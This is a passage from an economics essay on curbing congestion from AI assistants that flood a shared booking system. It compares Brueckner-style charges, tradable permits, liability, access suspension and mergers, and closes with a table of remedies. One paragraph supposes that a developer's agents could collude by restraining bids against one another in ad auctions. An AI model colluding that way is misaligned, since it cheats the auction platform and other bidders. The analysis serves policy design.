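A charge makes a principal pay for the harm that falls on others. On roads, economists set it at the full cost of the delay that one more car causes, because a single driver bears almost none of that delay. Brueckner argues that airports need a different rule, because an airline already bears the delay to its own flights. His charge is the damage from one more flight multiplied by 1 minus the airline's share of flights. Delta, with more than 70 percent of Atlanta's flights in 2009, would pay about 30 percent of the damage, and AirTran, with about 10 percent of flights, would pay about 90 percent. At quiet hours, when one more flight delays nobody, neither would pay anything.

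On the booking system, where each aggressive assistant does 10 units of damage, the rule gives these charges.

| Principal | Damage it bears itself | Charge under Brueckner's rule | Total it faces | Smallest charge that changes its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm (40%) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mid-sized firm (20%) | 2 | 8 | 10 | just over 1 |
| Individual (1%) | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | just over 2.9 |

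The smallest charges work only if the operator knows what flooding is worth to each principal. Brueckner's rule requires the operator to know only the damage and each principal's share of it. The large firm's urgent assistants gain 6 each from flooding, so with no charge the firm lets them flood. Under the rule, the firm would bear 6 in charges and 4 in delay for each one, so it would hold them back. A principal that gained 12 would still flood and pay, and the group would be 2 units better off. Ordinary flooding gains 3, so no principal would pay these charges for it.

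Small users will object to paying 9.9 when a large firm pays 6 for the same thing. Brueckner considers the pattern efficient because it leaves every principal facing the full 10, but he expects small airlines to oppose it fiercely and thinks a practical scheme may have to charge everyone the same. On the booking system, a flat charge of 10 would make the large firm face 14, so it would give up uses worth 12 or 13 that do only 10 of damage. A flat charge of 6 would make an individual face 6.1, too little to prevent flooding worth 7. These errors matter only if gains vary. If flooding never gains anyone more than 3, a flat charge of 3 stops all three kinds of principal, so no one would pay it and its fairness would matter little.

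A charge that falls with size also gives small principals a reason to appear large. Suppose a broker registers 40 individuals' assistants under one account and qualifies for the charge of 6. Each individual still bears damage of only 0.1, so any of them would flood for a gain above 6.1. The operator therefore has to check that the same party both sets the limits for all the assistants on an account and bears their delays.

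Brueckner's discount for size assumes that a large principal, such as a big airline, takes into account the delay it causes itself. It has no reason to do so if small rivals would replace every flight it cut, and in that case he would charge every airline for the full damage it causes. Economists still disagree about which case describes airlines, so an airport could be wrong to choose either rule. A discount leaves too many flights if the airline ignores its own delay, and a full charge removes too many if the airline already accounts for it.

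Charges limit delay even when newcomers are waiting to join. In the booking system example, people join until the delay costs them as much as telephoning, which costs 6. A charge of 2 per user would stop new arrivals once the delay cost each user 4. Users would be no better off, because 4 of delay and 2 of charge still add up to 6, but the operator would collect money it could spend on more servers.

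When harm rises with use, the charge has to change too. In Pigou's two-road example, the best split puts half the cars on the short road, where one more car delays the others by half an hour in total. A charge worth half an hour per car would lead individual drivers to that split. Two equal operators would need to pay only a quarter of an hour's worth per car, and a single operator would not need to pay anything.

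A regulator that cannot see which agents do harm may have to charge for something cruder, such as AI capacity, and Pinter finds that this can backfire. In his example economy, which makes software and consumer devices, extra AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce. This raises software prices and leads software agents to put more of their capacity into useful work. As a result, a small charge on capacity in one sector raises human welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it. Requiring firms to spend more on checking their agents does not reliably help either, because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. Shifting some spending from new capacity to checking can help.

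### Capping the total

An operator can also cap the amount of aggressive behaviour directly. When Brueckner wrote, four congested US airports issued a limited number of slots, each a right to take off or land in a given period, and let airlines trade them.

Suppose flooding the booking system is worth 12 to ten individuals and 3 to everyone else. The group does best if only those ten flood, so the operator issues ten permits. If the large firm receives four of them, it will sell them, because a permit is worth 3 to the firm and up to 12 to a buyer. The firm can ignore its own delay, because ten assistants will flood whether it sells or not. This is why Brueckner concludes that caps work equally well whether or not large airlines count the delay they cause themselves. Everyone faces the same market price, so small users can no longer complain that they pay a higher rate. The refill rate also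 drops to zero, because a newcomer can't flood without a permit.

In theory, permits end up with the same holders whether they are auctioned or given away and then traded. The two methods differ in who gets the money, which matters a great deal to current holders. In 2008 the US aviation regulator proposed taking back a small percentage of airlines' slots at New York airports each year and auctioning them. The airlines objected to paying for something they held for free, and the regulator withdrew the plan.

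Brueckner's argument assumes that holders use all their slots. If the operator mistakenly issued 30 permits, the large firm would avoid 4 units of damage for each one it bought and left unused, and an individual with an ordinary gain would sell for a little over 3. The firm could therefore remove some of the excess at a profit. It couldn't do this without the cap, because others would take its place. But a firm could also buy permits and leave them unused to shut out competitors.

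Caps are most clearly better than charges when harm starts only past a limit. Suppose the assistants have 100 separate owners and the booking system crashes when more than 60 assistants are aggressive. A flat charge below 3 would let nearly all of them flood the system, and a charge above 3 would stop even the 60 that could do so safely. A cap of 60 allows the right number even if the operator doesn't know the gain. The economist Martin Weitzman set out the general rule in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974): limits on quantity are safer when the damage from each extra unit rises steeply, and prices are safer when that damage is fairly steady but the value of what people give up is uncertain and rises steeply.

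Someone still has to choose the total. The New York airlines complained that the regulator's hourly limits were too low, and Brueckner warns that cautious limits keep out travellers who need to fly at busy hours. The economist Joseph Daniel objects that half-hour slots are too coarse, because spreading a cluster of departures by ten minutes can greatly reduce a queue. His objection is stronger for software, because a thousand assistants that each keep within a daily limit can still bring down a server if they all start at midnight. The limit therefore has to apply over seconds.

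Permits for agents could be much finer-grained than airport slots, because agents can trade them without involving their owners. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. The assistant whose user cares less gives way in return for payment in a currency made for agents, which it spends on something its user wants more. They propose auctioning scarce resources, but warn that more capable assistants with more computing power tend to negotiate better deals. A trading system could therefore put most permits in the hands of people with the best agents, even when others need them more.

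### Making principals pay afterwards

Liability raises the harm share by making whoever caused the loss bear it. If the mid-sized firm had to compensate everyone its assistants delayed, its share would rise from 20 percent to 100. Even an uncertain penalty might be enough. The firm gains 1 on balance from an aggressive assistant and does 8 units of damage to others, so it would hold back if it expected to pay for that damage more than one time in eight. An individual gains 2.9 and does 9.9 units of damage to others, so the chance of having to pay would need to be above 29 percent.

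On the booking system, the real chance of liability is close to zero, because each victim loses 0.1, which is too little to sue over. Liability works better for harm that falls heavily on a few victims who can prove it, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face. When harm is spread thinly, a regulator that can fine the firm without waiting for a victim to sue is more likely to act.

The harder problem is that some principals cannot pay for the damage their agents do. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, called them "judgment proof" in a 1986 article. Suppose an assistant has a 1 percent chance of bringing down the booking system and doing 500 units of damage, and its owner can remove the risk with checks that cost 4. The expected damage is 5, so an owner who would have to pay all of it buys the checks. An owner with only 100 units to lose expects to pay 1 and skips them, as would any owner with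 less than 400. So liability has the least effect on small principals, who also bear the least of the harm without it.

Shavell found that the shortfall depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, which makes people pay for harm however careful they were, anyone whose assets are smaller than the harm takes too little care. Under a negligence rule, people who meet the standard of care pay nothing, so some people with assets smaller than the harm still meet it. Compulsory insurance can also help if the insurer can see whether a customer has made the checks and sets premiums accordingly.

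Another remedy is to hold a richer party responsible. The developer whose model runs 40 of the assistants gained 0.5 from allowing each customer to flood and lost 0.2 in revenue, so it would forbid flooding if it expected to pay more than the difference of 0.3, about 3 percent of the remaining harm. This small liability is enough because the developer collects only a small part of what flooding is worth to the customer.

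Developers may be able to pass liability back to their customers by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says that they push it onto smaller firms this way. It has drafted a model state bill that would impose strict liability, on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, so the victim could still be compensated if the user had no money. But the developer would then be paying for users' choices that it may not have been able to see, and it might respond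 by refusing small customers.

Several proposals in the US Congress would move in this direction. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability framework for AI systems (text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee).

The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, and it would have raised OpenAI's harm share before the event instead of leaving the matter to later lawsuits.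 It fits the booking system less well, because an assistant that floods the system on its user's instructions is doing what the user intended. Whether the rule covered that case would depend on whose intention counts.

The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promises civil penalties for violations, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, a developer that discounted the future, or a manager with a quarterly target, would have little reason to take those measures into account.

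### Controlling access

By Olson's definition, a selective incentive must be worth more to a member than that member's share of the cost of the collective good, or it won't change what the member does. For an individual on the booking system, that means a reward or penalty worth more than 2.9.

He thought that such incentives usually come from organisations that already provide something else. A group that only lobbied for a common benefit would have nothing to offer or withhold. In his account, American labour unions became stable only once they concentrated on bargaining with employers, who could require workers to join. Doctors stayed in medical societies partly for help in malpractice suits and for the technical journals. He saw the political influence of both as a by-product of these services.

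A service that agents need is in the same position, since it can refuse to serve them. Suppose access to the booking system is worth 20 to an individual, and the operator suspends anyone it catches flooding. An individual will hold back if the chance of being caught is above 14.5 percent. Because the penalty is the loss of the service, it requires no court and works even if the user has no assets. The operator could also offer a reward, for example by answering the assistants that keep to the limit first.

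Voluntary pledges are a weaker remedy. One of Olson's critics suggested that a large group could ask its members to pledge contributions, on the understanding that the good would disappear unless nearly everyone signed. Olson replied that each member would still prefer to let the others sign, unless every signature was required. In that case, any member could demand a bribe for signing.

Whether an operator enforces its rules depends on its own gains and losses. An operator that charges per request earns money from flooding and may tolerate it until its customers start to leave. The threshold test therefore applies again, to the operator as principal. An operator that does enforce its limits may lose users to a rival with looser limits, as the restrained road operator did.

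Suspension also deters little if a new account is free, because the penalty is only the few minutes it takes to register again, however valuable access is. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which let an agent prove facts about itself or its owner. But a credential is useful only if many services ask for it, and they point out that no single actor controls how open the agent economy is to the rest of the economy. Changing that openness is also a collective action problem. A small code-hosting site can shut a crawler out only from its own pages, and the crawler can still download from millions of other sites on the open internet.

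The power to exclude can also serve other ends. Olson describes a doctor who, after founding a cooperative hospital, lost his membership of the medical society, and with it his insurance and the chance to have other doctors testify for him. Olson also observes that people who join for the private benefits have a reason to stay even if they disagree with what the leaders do. A platform that users depended on in the same way could treat its own agents leniently or ban a competitor's for "aggression", and most users would stay.

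### Letting control concentrate

A merger needs no gatekeeper or court, and only the merged firm has to estimate the damage. The two firms with 20 assistants each restrained all 40 once they had merged. Regulators also find it easier to watch a few large principals than thousands of small ones.

However, the merged firm counts every effect it has on itself, including the effect of its sales on its own prices. By Olson's rule, a firm stops expanding when its market share reaches the elasticity of demand. If that elasticity is 0.3, two firms with 20 percent of the market each would keep expanding, but a merged firm with 40 percent would cut its output and raise the price. The threshold share on the booking system is also 30 percent, so the merger that makes the firm restrain its assistants could make it overcharge its customers for the same reason. Similarly, Pinter's large controller diverts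 more capacity because this lowers wages.

Olson also explains when such price rises fail. Firms that hold back output to keep prices up usually need all their competitors to do the same, because one outsider that can expand cheaply will take the benefit. The outsider brings the high price back down, just as newcomers slow a fast booking system. A merger therefore works best against flooding where the refill rate is low, but in such a market there is also nobody to stop the merged firm from raising its prices.

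In online advertising, an agency that controls several advertisers' bids can harm the other side of the market without any merger. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (2020), by Francesco Decarolis, Maris Goldmanis and Antonio Penta, studies agencies that bid for several advertisers in the same auction. If three advertisers value one advertising space at 10, 8 and 5, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the first wins and pays 8 when they bid separately. An agency bidding for the first two can lower the second one's bid and win the space for 5, so the advertisers gain 3 and the auction platform loses 3. Real auctions sell several spaces at once, and the researchers found that the kind Google used lost more revenue and allocated spaces less efficiently under such bidding than an alternative used by Facebook. An AI developer whose agents bid for thousands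 of customers could do the same by having the agents restrain their bids against one another.

Concentration can also weaken the threats that keep people cooperating. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, return to Pigou's two roads, this time with people travelling every day. Their planners are companies that recommend routes for driverless cars, but any passenger can override the recommendation and take the short road. The researchers look for a routing scheme that meets four conditions.

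- No group of passengers gains by ignoring its planner.
- No planner gains by sending more of its cars along the short road.
- Traffic always returns to the best split, half the cars on each road.
- No planner ever punishes others by a choice that leaves every planner, itself included, worse off.

Such a scheme provably exists if every planner has less than a quarter of the traffic. If there are only one or two planners, or if one planner has more than half of the traffic, no scheme can meet even the first and last conditions together.

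This doesn't conflict with the ordinary equilibrium, in which trips on these roads are shortest under a single operator. Operators there own their cars and passengers have no say, so a single operator can send half the cars the long way. A planner whose passengers can refuse the long way has to make refusing unprofitable.

Under the best split, passengers take turns on the short road, which then takes half an hour, so each averages 0.75 hours. A passenger who took the short road every day would do better, so the planners respond by routing selfishly for a while, as they would if they met only once. This deters passengers only if selfish routing makes the short road take longer than 0.75 hours. With four equal planners it takes 0.8 hours, so passengers are deterred. With two it takes 0.67 hours, so a passenger who uses it every day comes out ahead even during the punishment. With one planner,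 selfish routing is already the best split, so it deters no one. The mechanism works only when the ordinary equilibrium is bad enough, and concentrating traffic among fewer planners improves that equilibrium.

Weaker threats also have to last longer. By the formula in the proof, four equal planners would route selfishly for 12 days after a defection, and ten equal planners for 5. If the largest planner controls between a quarter and a half of the traffic, whether that share is acceptable depends on how the rest is divided. A 40 percent share among many tiny planners would still be acceptable, because selfish routing would put 80 percent of cars on the short road.

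Geffner and colleagues prove this only for Pigou's roads and conjecture that other networks have similar limits. The scheme also requires people to care enough about future trips, and planners to notice when too many cars take the short road. For AI agents, it suggests that the benefit of a large principal depends on who controls the agents' configuration. A firm that sets its own assistants' limits can restrain them alone, but a platform whose users can switch the limits off may need those users to fear how competitors would react.

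Scholars of international relations have made a similar argument about dominant states. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy by keeping its markets open to other countries' unsold goods, continuing to lend abroad, and lending freely in a crisis. In his view, Britain was no longer able to do this and the United States was unwilling. Later writers turned this into the theory of hegemonic stability, in which international order depends on a state large enough to gain from supplying it. In Olson's terms, such a state makes the world a privileged group.

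Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), argued that the theory holds only under special conditions. Many benefits of international order are not collective goods, since a powerful state can deny others access to its markets. It can also force smaller states to pay, which makes it more like a government collecting taxes than a generous leader whom they exploit. He also used Schelling's k to argue that when a dominant state declines, a few middling states may cooperate in its place because they can no longer rely on it.

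The booking system shows how this might happen. With 40 assistants, the large firm restrains its own even if no one else does, and the mid-sized firm, with 20, doesn't. If the large firm shrinks to 25 and individuals take over the other 15, neither firm will restrain its assistants alone. If both do, 45 assistants are restrained instead of 40, and each firm ends at −5.5 per assistant, against −7 if neither does. Each could still do better by cheating, so cooperation depends on the firms watching each other and expecting to meet again. If the large firm's 40 assistants had instead passed to 40 individuals, the mid-sized firm would have had no other firm to cooperate with.

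### Matching the remedy to the harm

The table begins with cases where one principal is large enough to restrain its agents, because the fringe may still need a remedy. "Below" means that the largest principal's harm share is under the threshold g/H. No row starts with a merger, because an agreement on limits between two or three principals can achieve the same restraint, is easier to undo, and doesn't by itself give them control over prices.

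| Largest harm share | Refill rate | Shape of the harm | Remedy to try first | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Low | Each agent adds the same amount | Leave the large principal alone and put charges or access limits on the fringe | The large principal uses its size to raise prices |
| Above | High | Each agent adds the same amount | A cap on the total, or the full charge for everyone | The operator sets the total or the charge wrongly |
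| Below, but two or three principals together are above | Low | Each agent adds the same amount | An agreement between them, with published request counts | One cheats, or they go on to agree on prices |
| Far below | Low or high | Each agent adds the same amount | Access limits if one operator controls entry, otherwise a charge | Suspended users open new accounts |
| Any | Low or high | Rises with use | A charge that rises with use | Small users resist paying a higher rate |
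| Any | Low or high | Starts past a limit | A cap safely below the limit | Nobody knows where the limit is |
| Any | Irrelevant | One agent can do all of it | Access checks, and liability for a party that can pay | The culprit is untraceable or has no assets |
| Close to zero, because outsiders bear the harm | Low or high | Any | Penalties that a regulator can impose without a lawsuit | Nobody can show whose agents did it |
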